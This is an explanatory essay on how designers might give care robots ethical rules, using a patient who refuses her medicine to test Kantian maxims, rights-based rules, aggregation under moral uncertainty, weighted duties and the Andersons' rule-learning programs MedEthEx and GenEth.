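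| When a patient tells me something in confidence, I will reveal it to her doctor, to protect her health | Patients stop confiding, and doctors learn nothing | Forbidden |
| When a patient at 14 Elm Road tells me something in confidence, I will reveal it to her doctor, to protect her health | Almost nothing changes | Permitted |

All three maxims describe the same call to the same doctor, but the first leaves out the request for secrecy and the second leaves out the medicine. The designer wanted the test to tell her whether the secrecy matters more than the medicine, but she has to decide that before the test can begin. She also has to supply the facts about how people would react. If patients began to hide their tablets because they knew that robots report refusals, the first maxim would defeat itself too.

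The third maxim is an example of what philosophers call tailoring, which means adding details until a maxim passes. Singh's example is "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money", which passes because so few people would be lying. A name or an address is morally irrelevant, but the program cannot determine that, and Singh leaves the problem to future work. Olson prevents this by leaving circumstances out of the maxim, but the designer can still choose how to describe the act. Olson concedes that the logic might permit a murder if the input described it, accurately, as destroying a collection of cells.

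Describing a maxim fairly takes social knowledge. Singh gives the example of a man whose maxim is that, because he is a man, he will marry another man in order to share his life with him. This maxim seems to fail because the human race would die out if all men acted on it. Kantians often reply that it misdescribes why people marry, and that the right maxim, which begins "When I love a man", passes. Someone who did not already understand marriage would have no reason to prefer the second version.

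Real situations still have to be translated into maxims. Singh imagines an "input parser" that would do this, perhaps with the help of machine learning, but did not build one. A language model could now produce a maxim from an account of the scene in seconds, but the model would then be making the contested moral judgement, and Isabelle would only prove what followed from it. Olson accepts that translating a situation into a maxim probably still requires moral intuition.

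White's *Autonomous Reboot* describes a challenge that Ryan Tonkens issued in 2009. A Kantian machine would have to be rational and free, but machine ethicists want it to be perfectly ethical, and a machine that is free to choose can presumably choose badly. This is a problem for anyone who wants the robot to be a moral agent, but a designer can still test a proposed rule herself. The maxim is then her own, "When users confide in our robots, we will have the robots tell their doctors, to protect their health," and she still has to describe it honestly.

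### Rules from human rights

A designer could start from human rights instead. Like Kant's ethics, they protect individuals from being sacrificed for a larger total benefit, and they have the practical advantage of being set out in treaties that governments have signed. But human rights documents are general too. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 protects people from "arbitrary" interference with their privacy, and it includes medical care in the right to an adequate standard of living. The European Convention on Human Rights lets public authorities interfere with private life where the law provides for it and the protection of health makes it necessary. Somebody still has to decide whether one missed tablet is a serious enough risk to the patient's health to justify a phone call that intrudes on her privacy. Courts make such decisions after hearing both sides, often years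 later, but the robot has to act that evening.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, propose a method for getting from an ethical principle to an action. They write each of the machine's rules as an action plan, "If certain facts hold, then do A". They then derive a test proposition from the principle. This is a factual statement that must be true for the plan to be ethical, and they use observation or machine learning to establish whether it is. They apply the method to principles of universalization, autonomy and utility, but a designer could also try it with a right to privacy.

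For the plan "If the patient refuses a dose, tell her doctor", one designer might choose the test proposition "The patient has agreed that her doctor may know about missed doses", which the robot can check against a record. Another might choose "Missing this dose would put her life in danger", which the robot can check against a list of drugs. The two robots would treat the same patient differently, but both designers could cite the right to privacy and its exceptions, because the word "privacy" does not determine which proposition to test.

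### Ethics as a technical manual

Even with good descriptions and good facts, following the resulting rules might not amount to acting ethically. Critics of virtue ethics, which is mainly about what kind of person to be, complain that it cannot tell people what to do. Julia Annas (2003) defends it in *Being Virtuous and Doing the Right Thing*, replying that it can, in the only sense anyone should reasonably want.

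Annas rejects what study questions from Oxford University Press call a "manual model" of morality, which gives specific and decisive answers about what to do. The questions also mention her comparison with builders, in which beginners consult experts but a fully skilled builder does not. In *Virtue and Heroism*, Annas (2016) adds that a theory that tells adults what to do plays the role parents have for small children. She also points out that rules about kinds of action are often too general to help. A rule against lying, for example, does not settle whether a tactful remark is a lie. The universal-law programs face the same problem of how to describe an action.

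*A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics (2023)* draws on Annas to formulate the "technical manual objection". People can assemble a computer by following instructions without understanding how it works. The objection is that top-down systems treat ethics the same way, so there is little reason to trust their ethical wisdom. For example, an experienced nurse might notice that a patient refuses her tablet only on days when it makes her too dizzy to garden, but a robot that strictly follows the rule "ask again after an hour" would never find this out. Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, make a broader objection. They argue that human reason includes working out which problems are worth solving, while a machine that applies a code of conduct only solves the problems it is given.

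The 2023 defence replies that the objection is serious for machines meant to have the judgement to handle hard cases, but that top-down rules are good enough in settings where ethical questions have fairly uncontroversial answers. The paper argues that in these settings they are better than the alternatives, partly because they are more predictable. Designers who wrote the decision procedure have a better idea of what the machine will do than if it kept changing its own procedure by learning. The rules are also more scrutable, meaning that people can examine how the machine reached a decision. The paper suggests leaving weightier and more complicated decisions to people.

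Both advantages are real. Isabelle's list of the facts in each proof shows that the proof in the murderer case didn't use Korsgaard's assumptions. But the advantages apply only to the reasoning that starts from the maxim. If a learned system wrote the maxim, an inspector could follow every line of the proof without finding out why the robot treated the patient's remark as a medical report instead of something said in confidence.

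The reply also gives up most of the original ambition of building a machine that could work out the right action in situations its designers had not foreseen. Where the answers are uncontroversial, the designers already know them and can write the rules without deriving them from Kant. The universal-law test would still be useful for checking those rules. Suppose a company's robots mark every message to the doctor as urgent, because urgent messages get faster replies. The rule works well for that company's patients and might be justified by a utilitarian calculation for one household. But if every company did the same, "urgent" would mean nothing. Applying the test shows that the rule works only while others don't follow it.

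In the medicine-refusal case, it is uncontroversial that the robot should not lie about what the tablet is or physically force the patient to take a vitamin, and that it should call an ambulance if she collapses. Whether to tell her doctor against her wishes is controversial, so by the paper's own standard a person should decide. Handing the decision to a person would itself reveal the refusal, so the designer would have to agree with the patient beforehand on who may be told.

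## Which moral theory should designers use when philosophers disagree?

A rule derived from a moral theory is only as well justified as the choice of that theory. If a designer derives "switch off the television until she takes the tablet" from utilitarianism, a daughter who rejects utilitarianism has no reason to accept the rule, however carefully the designer calculated the consequences. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) points out that designers of a system that reasons from explicit rules have to choose the theory before they build the system, and the theory stays the same while the system is in use. A wrong choice could therefore affect every decision the robot makes.

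Philosophers can't settle the matter for designers. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy research, surveyed the profession in autumn 2020. In its *Survey Results*, 37% of the 1,741 philosophers who answered the question on moral theory accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism. Some endorsed more than one theory, while 25% endorsed only virtue ethics, 21% only consequentialism and 20% only deontology. Only 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey, so the true shares may differ, but these results don't look like a consensus.

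The most popular of the three theories is also the hardest to turn into rules. On a separate question, 34% of 984 philosophers leaned towards moral particularism, the view that sound moral judgement does not depend on general principles. They would doubt a top-down rule from any moral theory.

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, calls it risky for a designer to pick the theory she believes, and finds it hard to name anyone who recommends doing so. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that machines should be consequentialist, because it makes little sense to build one that follows moral rules if the results are very bad for humanity. Robinson replies that people who accepted this would still disagree about which version of consequentialism to build.

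### Acting under moral uncertainty

In 2017 Kyle Bogosian, quoted by Robinson, proposed designing machines to be "fundamentally uncertain about morality". He argues that a correct moral theory may exist but nobody knows which one it is, so a machine should give some weight to the judgements of several. One attraction is that a robot that hedges between theories seems less likely to do something appalling that only one of them recommends, though Robinson warns that this first impression may prove wrong on closer examination.

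The usual way to hedge is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, a rule that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) discuss in *Moral Uncertainty*. An action's choiceworthiness under a theory is how good or bad the action is according to that theory. The designer's credence in a theory is the probability she gives to its being correct, and her credences add up to 1. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don’t Know*, write the core of the rule like this:

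W(a) = Σ C(t) × Wₜ(a), over every theory t

W(a) is the overall choiceworthiness of action a, C(t) is the credence in theory t, and Wₜ(a) is the choiceworthiness of a under t. The robot performs the action with the highest W.

In Robinson's example, Emma thinks she and Fred are obliged to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred disagrees. Suppose each is 50% likely to be right. Keeping the money would be very bad if Emma is right, while giving it away would be only mildly bad if Fred is right. The rule might then require them to give the money, to be safe.

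For the patient who refuses her tablet, suppose a designer has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rights-based theory. The utilitarian scores are the earlier totals, with the harm of being overridden set at −3 a day. Under the rights-based theory, the patient is entitled to refuse, so accepting her refusal scores 0, asking again scores −2 because it puts slight pressure on her, and switching off the television scores −20 because it is coercive. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.

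| Robot's action | Utilitarian score | Rights-based score | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −28 | 0 | −16.8 |
| Ask again in an hour | −22 | −2 | −14.0 |
| Switch off the television | −13 | −20 | −15.8 |

The robot should ask again, even though neither theory ranks that option first. People often compromise this way when they are unsure, and the result seems sensible.

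But it depends on using the same units for both theories, and neither theory provides a way to work out how many days of illness equal one act of coercion. Suppose the designer multiplies all the rights-based scores by 50, to −100 for asking again and −1,000 for switching off the television. The ranking and the ratios between the scores stay the same. If she also cuts her credence in that theory to 0.1, accepting the refusal comes to −25.2, asking again to −29.8 and switching off the television to −111.7. The robot therefore accepts the refusal, which utilitarianism ranks last, even though she is 90% confident in utilitarianism.

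An absolute prohibition makes this worse. If a theory says coercion is wrong whatever the benefits, coercion's score is in effect minus infinity, and any credence above zero in that theory rules it out. Philosophers call this kind of domination fanaticism, as in the title of *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023). Utilitarianism can dominate in the same way when very many people are affected. If the tablet treated a dangerous infection that could spread through a city, the harm from leaving the infection untreated could outweigh the patient's rights even at a very low credence in utilitarianism.

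In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) observed that many moral theories deny that people should always maximize expected utility, so it doesn't seem possible just to insert them into a formula that does so. A Kantian, for example, may reasonably object to giving coercion any numerical score, such as −20.

### Voting among theories

*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023), following Bogosian, sorts moral theories by how much information they supply. Some give scores that designers can compare with other theories' scores. Others give scores that make sense only within the theory, and others only rank the options. The formula works as it stands only if all the scores are comparable.

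When theories rank the options, the philosopher William MacAskill suggested treating them as voters in an election, with each theory's vote weighted by the decision-maker's credence in it. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* examines one voting method, the Borda count, for use in machines. Under this method, an option gets one point from a theory for every option that the theory ranks below it. In the medicine-refusal case, switching off the television gets two points from utilitarianism, which has a credence of 0.6, and none from the rights-based theory, so its score is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Asking again scores 1.0 and accepting the refusal 0.8, so the robot switches off the television.

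Multiplying one theory's scores by 50 now makes no difference, because only the order counts. Voting therefore avoids the problem of units, which is a large part of its appeal for machines. But the robot also ignores real differences in strength, so a theory on which the television is trivial has the same influence as one on which it is an outrage.

Adding an option can also change the result of a Borda count, even if the robot would never choose that option. Suppose a programmer adds a fourth action, asking every ten minutes until bedtime. Both theories rank this below asking once, since it annoys the patient more and works no better. But utilitarianism ranks it above accepting the refusal, and the rights-based theory ranks it above switching off the television. Switching off the television now gets 1.8 points and asking once gets 2.0, so the robot asks once instead.

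MacAskill and colleagues also discuss variance voting, for theories whose scores are meaningful but have no common unit. The designer rescales each theory's scores to have the same spread, then applies the expected-choiceworthiness formula. With the three original options, this method narrowly favours switching off the television when the credence in utilitarianism is 0.6, and asking again when it is 0.55.

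So the same two theories, with the same scores and credences, can lead to different actions depending on how designers combine them. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that when designers combine people's moral views, choosing the procedure is a moral decision. The arithmetic here suggests that the same is true when they combine theories.

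Designers also need a source for the credences. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes MacAskill's framework as using the user's own credences, which would let the patient's views affect how her robot treats her. Martinho and colleagues replace the credence in a theory with the share of the population whose choices fit it, which is close to a vote. The PhilPapers figures are hard to use as credences because "deontology" is a family of theories, not a single theory with scores attached. 26% of the philosophers who answered the question on moral realism leaned towards anti-realism. If they are right that there are no moral facts, it is unclear what a 30% chance of a theory's being correct would mean.

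Robinson sees no way to avoid such choices by adding another method for settling disagreements. People who disagree about a seat-belt law may also disagree about whether to settle it by a vote or by hedging, and then about how to settle that disagreement. Eventually the designer has to start from a method that not everyone accepts. Robinson advises starting where the moral risk is lowest, counting both the chance of being wrong and how much would be lost, though she admits this may not single out one approach.

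### Several duties with weights

Robinson compares two people choosing dinner. One thinks health and taste both matter, while the other thinks only one of them matters but isn't sure which. Both will choose food that is reasonably healthy and reasonably tasty, so an observer couldn't tell them apart. In the same way, a robot that is uncertain between a theory of welfare and a theory of rights may behave just like one whose designer is certain that welfare and rights both count.

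This second position is pluralism, and W. D. Ross's list of prima facie duties is the best-known version. A pluralist designer can accept what is plausible in both utilitarianism and Kantianism without deciding which is right, but she must still decide how much each duty weighs. Ross gave the duties no numerical weights, and he thought people could have only a "probable opinion" about which duty prevails in a particular conflict.

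The simplest solution is to rank the principles in a strict order. Charisi and colleagues describe a system by Dennis and others that ranks abstract principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". The program receives information from outside sources about which principles each possible action would violate, then picks the least unethical action by that ranking. The ranking is easy to inspect, but it is a poor fit for Ross, who did not think that one duty always comes first. If "do not coerce" ranks above "prevent harm", the robot will accept a refusal of insulin just as it would a refusal of a vitamin, even though going without insulin can be far more dangerous.

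*Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do* (Pontier and Hoorn, 2012) describes a moral reasoner for medical settings that combines moral duties with utilitarianism and connectionism, which models thinking as a network of simple linked units. In a model of weighted duties, each action gets a rating for how far it serves or violates each duty, and the program multiplies each rating by that duty's weight and adds up the results. The calculation resembles a utilitarian one, except that it adds up duties. Pontier and Hoorn report that their system's decisions match the analysis of expert ethicists in health care.

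That match is the main reason to trust the weights, because neither Ross nor utilitarianism supplies them. The weights therefore get their authority from the ethicists, and matching a handful of verdicts leaves a lot of room. Suppose a designer rates the three actions from −2 to 2 on two duties:

| Robot's action | Autonomy | Preventing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Ask again in an hour | 1 | 0 |
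| Switch off the television | −2 | 1 |

If ethicists say that the robot should ask again, any weight for autonomy from just over a third to just under twice the weight of preventing harm reproduces their verdict. Suppose the robot must then either tell the doctor about the refusal (−1 for autonomy, 1 for preventing harm) or keep quiet (1 and −1). It tells the doctor if autonomy weighs half as much as preventing harm, but keeps quiet if autonomy weighs one and a half times as much, even though both weightings match the ethicists' verdict on the first question. More cases would narrow the range, so some researchers have programs learn from ethicists' verdicts how to balance duties against each other.

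Designers also have to interpret the duties. *Moral Coppélia*, by Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, describes a related system that treats autonomy both as self-determination and as making a meaningful choice. If the patient refuses because she has confused her tablet with somebody else's, accepting her refusal respects her self-determination but leaves her without a meaningful choice. Explaining which tablet it is would serve her autonomy better than saying nothing. A single rating for "autonomy" can hide the difference between these two senses, which the designer has to decide how to handle.

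### Does the choice of theory make a difference?

Disagreement over moral theory may matter less to designers than disagreement over how to act. Philosophers divide three ways over theory but agree much more on some practical questions. In the PhilPapers survey, 75% leaned towards the view that capital punishment is impermissible, and 82% towards the view that abortion in the first three months is permissible. If most theories led to the same behaviour from a care robot, a designer could build that behaviour without choosing a theory.

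In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) collected relevant evidence by asking about deception in two situations. In one, an older adult is learning to sort pills, a task in which mistakes can be fatal, and deception might keep the frustrated learner engaged. In the other, an adult or a robot playing Connect Four with a child could let the child win by playing badly or ignoring cheating.

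Each situation had a mild and a serious version. In the mild one, the older adult and the child each made one mistake. In the serious one, the adult got half the pills wrong and the child lost five games in a row. Both were frustrated in every version.

In January 2020 the team collected 100 valid responses from members of the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. These respondents answered yes or no based on their own opinion. The next month, 22 of 30 invited ethics experts answered similar questions by applying five formal frameworks in turn. They could also answer "uncertain". The team excluded those answers, which made up 22% of the experts' pill-sorting answers and 38% of their game answers.

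For each framework, the team tested whether people judged deception differently in the two situations. The table gives the p-values, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as evidence of a real difference.

| Basis for the answer | One mistake each | Serious difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Public's own opinion | 0.0553 | below 0.0001 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.2188 | 0.002 |
| Kantian ethics | 0.0625 | 0.0323 |
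| Social justice theory | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Ethics of care | 0.03125 | 0.001 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.125 | 0.0078 |

When the difficulties were serious, the public and the experts were significantly less willing to accept deception with the pills than with the game, except under social justice theory. When each person had made only one mistake, the difference was significant only under the ethics of care, which centres on relationships and people's needs.

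The differences between the frameworks may not mean much, because they rest on very few answers. The test counts experts who gave different answers for the two situations. In the one-mistake version, the ethics-of-care result is what the test gives when six experts changed their answers, all in the same direction, and the Kantian result is what it gives for five. One expert's answer therefore decides whether a framework counts as showing a difference. The exception for social justice theory rests on similarly small numbers.

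The agreement is also limited. The tests compare pills with games within each framework, but do not compare the frameworks with each other. They show that people applying quite different theories became more cautious about deception when the stakes were high, but those theories could still disagree about whether a robot may tell a learner who has just got half the pills wrong that he is doing well. The high rate of "uncertain" answers is also a problem for anyone hoping to derive rules from theories, since even specialists often would not say what a framework implied about a board game.

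Chen and colleagues want to use such findings in a robot that switches between frameworks depending on the situation. Someone would then have to decide when it switches, and that decision could matter more than the content of the frameworks. Robinson suggests a more modest approach, in which designers use agreement to settle the easy cases and then apply another method to the rest.

The details a designer gives each theory partly determine how many cases are easy. If she sets the harm of being overridden at −3 a day, utilitarianism ranks switching off the television first and the rights-based theory ranks it last. At −8 a day, both theories rank asking again above switching off the television, so she can rule out switching it off without deciding which theory is true. She would still have to choose between asking again and accepting the refusal, because the theories disagree about that at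 either figure.

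## Can a readable rule be learned from ethicists' verdicts?

Two ethicists who disagree about utilitarianism may still agree that a nurse should accept one patient's refusal of treatment and question another's. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, used such verdicts as training data. Their programs search for a general principle that reproduces the verdicts and state it as a short list of conditions that a person can read and dispute.

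The first of these programs was MedEthEx, which Anderson and colleagues described in the same 2006 article as Jeremy. It dealt with patients who refuse treatment, and the team fixed its duties and scales beforehand. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a more general successor, which starts with no duties and adds them as an ethicist enters cases.

### How the programs learn

Both programs use inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that looks for logical rules that fit a set of positive and negative examples. An ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible actions, chooses the better one, and scores each action on every relevant duty. A positive score means the action satisfies the duty, and a negative score means the action violates it.

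The program then subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's scores, and the differences form a positive example. Reversing the subtraction gives a negative example, because the principle must not rank the worse action above the better one.

A learned principle consists of one or more clauses. Each clause sets a minimum difference for each duty, and one action is preferable to another if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause:

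(Δd₁ ≥ v₁ and Δd₂ ≥ v₂ and …) or (another set of minimums) or …

Here Δd₁ is the difference between the two actions on the first duty, and v₁ is the minimum for that difference. The program starts with minimums so low that every example passes, then raises them until no negative example does. If a positive example now fails, the program adds a clause that covers it.

Anderson and Anderson illustrate this with a car that can take control from its driver. The car at first has three duties: preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. Scores run from −1 to 1, so the difference between two scores can run from −2 to 2.

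In the first case, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) on the three duties, and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist prefers leaving the driver alone, so the positive example is (0, 0, 2) and the negative example is (0, 0, −2). Both pass the starting minimums of −2. Raising the minimum for autonomy by one point shuts out the negative example, which gives this principle:

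Δautonomy ≥ −1

In the second case, the driver has been drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1), leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1), and the ethicist now prefers taking control. The positive example is (0, 2, −2) and the negative one is (0, −2, 2). The principle from the first case gets this backwards, because it looks only at autonomy. GenEth therefore adds a minimum for staying in lane to the existing clause, and a new clause for drivers who drift:

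(Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δlane ≥ 1

In other words, the car should leave the driver alone unless taking control would keep it in its lane better.

Later cases led the ethicist to add more duties. In one, a driver speeds to a hospital, so the ethicist added duties to keep to the speed limit and to prevent imminent harm to people. Another, in which a hay bale lies on the road and another vehicle is close behind, required wider scales. After six cases, the principle had five clauses.

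One of the five clauses is still "Δlane ≥ 1" with no other condition. Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child. Taking control would keep the car in its lane, so this clause makes taking control preferable, whatever happens to the child. Another clause makes leaving the driver alone preferable because it prevents harm, so the principle ranks each action above the other. None of the six cases involved a conflict between staying in lane and someone's safety, so nothing in them led the program to restrict the clause. Anderson and Anderson accept that six cases are too few for a complete principle and expect further cases to refine it. Because the clause is readable, an inspector can find this gap before a child is hurt and add the missing case.

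### When to challenge a patient's refusal

The dilemma in MedEthEx is similar to the medicine-refusal case. A competent adult has refused a treatment that a health professional recommended, and the professional can either accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy.

Accepting the refusal may allow no harm, some harm or severe harm, and the patient may lose no benefit, some benefit or a large one. The refusal may or may not be fully autonomous, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible combinations. For a refusal to be fully autonomous, the patient must understand her situation and what will probably happen without the treatment. She must also be free of outside constraints, such as pressure from others or lack of money, and of internal ones, such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational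 fears.

The team trained the program on four of the 18 combinations:

| Refusal | Harm if accepted | Benefit lost | Fully autonomous? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic for a probably fatal infection, on long-held religious grounds | Severe | Large | Yes | Accept |
| A medicine that eases some symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | None | Some | No | Accept |
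| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because the patient has convinced himself he has no cancer | Some | Some | No | Try again |
| Safe surgery to remove a large growth on the face, apparently because of depression | None | Large | No | Try again |

From these, MedEthEx learned a four-clause rule that the professional should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or lose a large benefit. Under this rule, the professional challenges the refusal in seven of the 18 combinations and accepts it in the other eleven. Anderson and colleagues report that the rule covers the 14 combinations it was not trained on. They also note that it fits Ross's view that avoiding harm matters more than doing good.

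A designer could not have got the same result by giving each duty a weight. In the antibiotic case, the verdict is to accept the refusal, though autonomy favours accepting by 3 points and each of the other two duties favours trying again by 4. Autonomy must therefore weigh more than one and a third times as much as the other two duties together. In the chemotherapy case, all three differences are 2 points and the verdict is to try again, so autonomy must weigh less than the other two together. No positive weights satisfy both conditions. Unlike a weighted sum, the clauses can express a view many people hold, that a refusal is decisive when the patient has thought it through but counts for much less when she is confused.

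Consider the patient who will have a week of painful illness without her tablet. If she understands this and refuses anyway, a robot that followed the MedEthEx principle would accept her decision, even if the illness would last a month or kill her. The utilitarian robot would stop accepting her refusal once the harm was great enough. If she refuses because she thinks the tablet is somebody else's, the MedEthEx robot should try again. If the tablet is a vitamin that would help her only slightly, it should accept even a confused refusal. It would never switch off her television, because the ethicists chose only between accepting and trying again.

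These are sensible answers, and nobody had to decide whether being overridden scores −3 or −8. But someone still has to make the difficult judgement of whether a refusal is fully autonomous. MedEthEx asked a human professional about the case and converted the replies into scores, whereas a home robot would have to make such judgements itself. If the patient says that the tablet makes her dizzy, that could be a good reason to refuse it, or a sign that medication is making her refusal less than fully autonomous. The principle gives opposite instructions in the two cases.

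### The robot that reminds and reports

The Andersons then put a learned principle into a Nao, the small humanoid robot that Vanderelst and Winfield also used. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, they write that they believe this prototype was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. The robot has to decide whether to notify an overseer, such as a nurse, when a patient refuses a dose. Under the principle that GenEth learned for this decision, it notifies the overseer if missing the dose would cause harm or lose a large benefit, and respects the refusal if only a small benefit is at stake.

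This resembles the MedEthEx principle but leaves out an important distinction between fully autonomous and doubtful refusals. MedEthEx gave accepting a fully autonomous refusal a higher score than accepting a doubtful one. The reminding principle scores autonomy only from −1 to 1, with no separate level for a refusal the patient has thought through, so any preventable harm is enough to trigger a report. A doctor using MedEthEx would accept the decision of the man who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, but the robot would report him to the nurse. A report is milder than an argument in one way, since the nurse can still accept his decision, but it goes against the request of a patient who has said "don't tell anyone".

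Anderson and Anderson also imagine a robot called ETHEL working in an assisted living facility. ETHEL reminds a resident to take a medicine that will make him more comfortable. He is busy talking and says he will take it later, which ETHEL accepts. By the next reminder, a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in much pain without the medicine. He ignores ETHEL, so it explains the problem to him and then informs a nurse. ETHEL responds differently because the medicine first counts as a benefit and later as preventing harm, although "more comfortable" and "in less pain" can describe the same effect.

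By 2018 the robot had six actions, which Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, list:

- charge its battery
- remind the patient and bring the medicine
- engage her if she has not moved for some time
- warn her that it will notify an overseer
- notify the overseer
- look for a task

The robot first reduces its situation to ten true-or-false perceptions, such as "low battery" and "refused medication". A decision tree converts these into scores for each action on seven duties. The robot then uses the principle to rank the actions and performs the top one. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) shows one set of scores, in which warning the patient lowers the autonomy score by 1 point and notifying the overseer lowers it by 2. Reminding her doesn't lower it and honours a commitment, so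 the robot reminds her. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes how the same team ran the system in simulation and on a real robot.

If the patient refuses, the robot warns her before it reports her. This is fairer than reporting her without notice, since she can change her mind. But the warning also puts pressure on her, and in the earlier program, MedEthEx, pressure from others made a decision count as less autonomous. If she swallows the tablet only to keep the nurse away, the robot has gained her compliance through the kind of pressure that would have made a refusal count as less autonomous in MedEthEx.

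The principle is also the only readable part of the system. The scores come from the decision tree, which the team derived from examples supplied by the project's own ethicist. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that much of the robot's knowledge was implicit and that it could not explain its actions. They propose rewriting that knowledge as formal arguments, so that the robot could explain why it chose one action and rejected another. An inspector needs those arguments as well as the principle, because changing a single score can move "notify" up or down the list.

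### Learning from a teacher

*Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022) uses inductive logic programming to learn prohibitions instead of preferences. In its example, a care-home robot consults a human teacher whenever it meets a new kind of situation. One resident asks the robot to take some insulin for her from another resident. From six labelled observations, the program learns that taking insulin from someone is unethical unless the robot knows that the person is not diabetic. This default is cautious, because the robot refuses when it has no information about the other resident.

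The program also learns that a resident who has tested positive for COVID-19 should not go out. Hal later applies this rule to a woman with no symptoms who wants to go to the gym, and explains to her why it refuses. These are worked examples, not trials with residents.

The insulin rule fits on one line, so its main fault is easy to see. If Dave is not diabetic, the rule allows Hal to take Dave's insulin without asking him. The program could not have learned that Dave's consent matters, because the only condition the researchers let it use was whether the robot knew Dave to be non-diabetic. The rule would have this fault even if all of Robin's verdicts were correct.

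GenEth can catch some missing conditions. When two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, it reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to revise a verdict, widen a scale or find another relevant feature. Widening the scale for benefit, for example, separates two of MedEthEx's training cases. If benefit ran only from −1 to 1, the patient with the virus and the patient with the growth on his face would have the same scores, but the ethicists accepted one refusal and challenged the other.

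This only works if the verdicts conflict. An ethicist who never thinks about privacy will give consistent verdicts that ignore it, and the program will not detect the omission. The eldercare robot's seven duties are to honour commitments, stay ready for work, minimize harm, do good, avoid a lack of interaction, respect autonomy and prevent prolonged immobility. Privacy is not among them, although one of the robot's six actions is to tell somebody else about the patient.

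Dyoub and colleagues say the shortage of training examples is one of their main challenges and a big problem for machine ethics in general. The Andersons' method deliberately admits only cases on which ethicists agree, which makes the shortage worse. The program then has to extend the principle to situations between those cases, and these may be the ones people argue about. Other researchers have been less selective. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues guide a robot with cases drawn from several ethical frameworks. In *METHAD*, Meier, Hein and colleagues present a machine-learned adviser for a range of dilemmas in medical institutions.

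General-purpose AI programs can now produce part of MedEthEx's answer without special training. The Hastings Center's *What If AI Could Be a Bioethics Scholar* describes giving such a program a case in which a patient refused a low-risk, high-benefit treatment. Within seconds, the program named the conflicting principles and recommended respecting the refusal if the patient was able to make the decision. MedEthEx has the advantage that people can trace each clause of its rule to the verdicts that produced it, which they can't do with a model if nobody can read how it reaches its judgements.

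### Where ethicists disagree

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with an "Ethical Turing Test," which compares a program's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, treatment refusals, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Their answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 cases, or 88%. A majority agreed with the program on every question, and all five did on 17.

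One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four disagreed with it on three, three, four and seven questions. Together they agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%, which is still high.

But about 60% of the questions were cases that the programs had trained on, and GenEth is designed to reproduce its training verdicts. Those questions therefore test whether other ethicists share those verdicts, and the result suggests that the project's ethicist was not eccentric. Only about 11 questions test how well the principles extend to new cases. Anderson and Anderson think that agreement would rise if the questions pointed more clearly to the ethically relevant features. It probably would, but nobody points out those features when a real patient refuses.

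The ethicists disagreed most about cases where a patient refused treatment and the choice was whether to try again or accept the patient's decision. MedEthEx deals with this same dilemma. In 2006, the "consensus" behind its verdicts came from a book by two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's ethicist, whose views the team took to reflect general opinion.

Anderson and Anderson (2015) reply in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists currently have no consensus. They expect this rule to exclude few robots, since people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how people should treat each other. GenEth can also show whether two ethicists disagree over which features matter, how strongly each is present, or how much weight each deserves.

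How many dilemmas this excludes depends on what counts as a consensus. Anderson and Anderson count majority agreement, and by that standard a machine could act in all 28 dilemmas. If one dissenter in five is enough to show genuine disagreement, it should not act in 11 of them. The majority standard is also fairly easy to meet when the project's ethicist is on the panel, because only two of the other four have to agree with that ethicist.

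The medicine-refusal case is a hard test for the reply. Anderson and Anderson think machines are unlikely to handle treatment refusals, which they consider too sensitive, and find medication reminders much more suitable. But a robot that gives reminders will face a refusal the first time a patient says no, and it can't avoid the decision then. The designer has to apply the reply earlier, when she chooses which patients the robot may remind and about which medicines.

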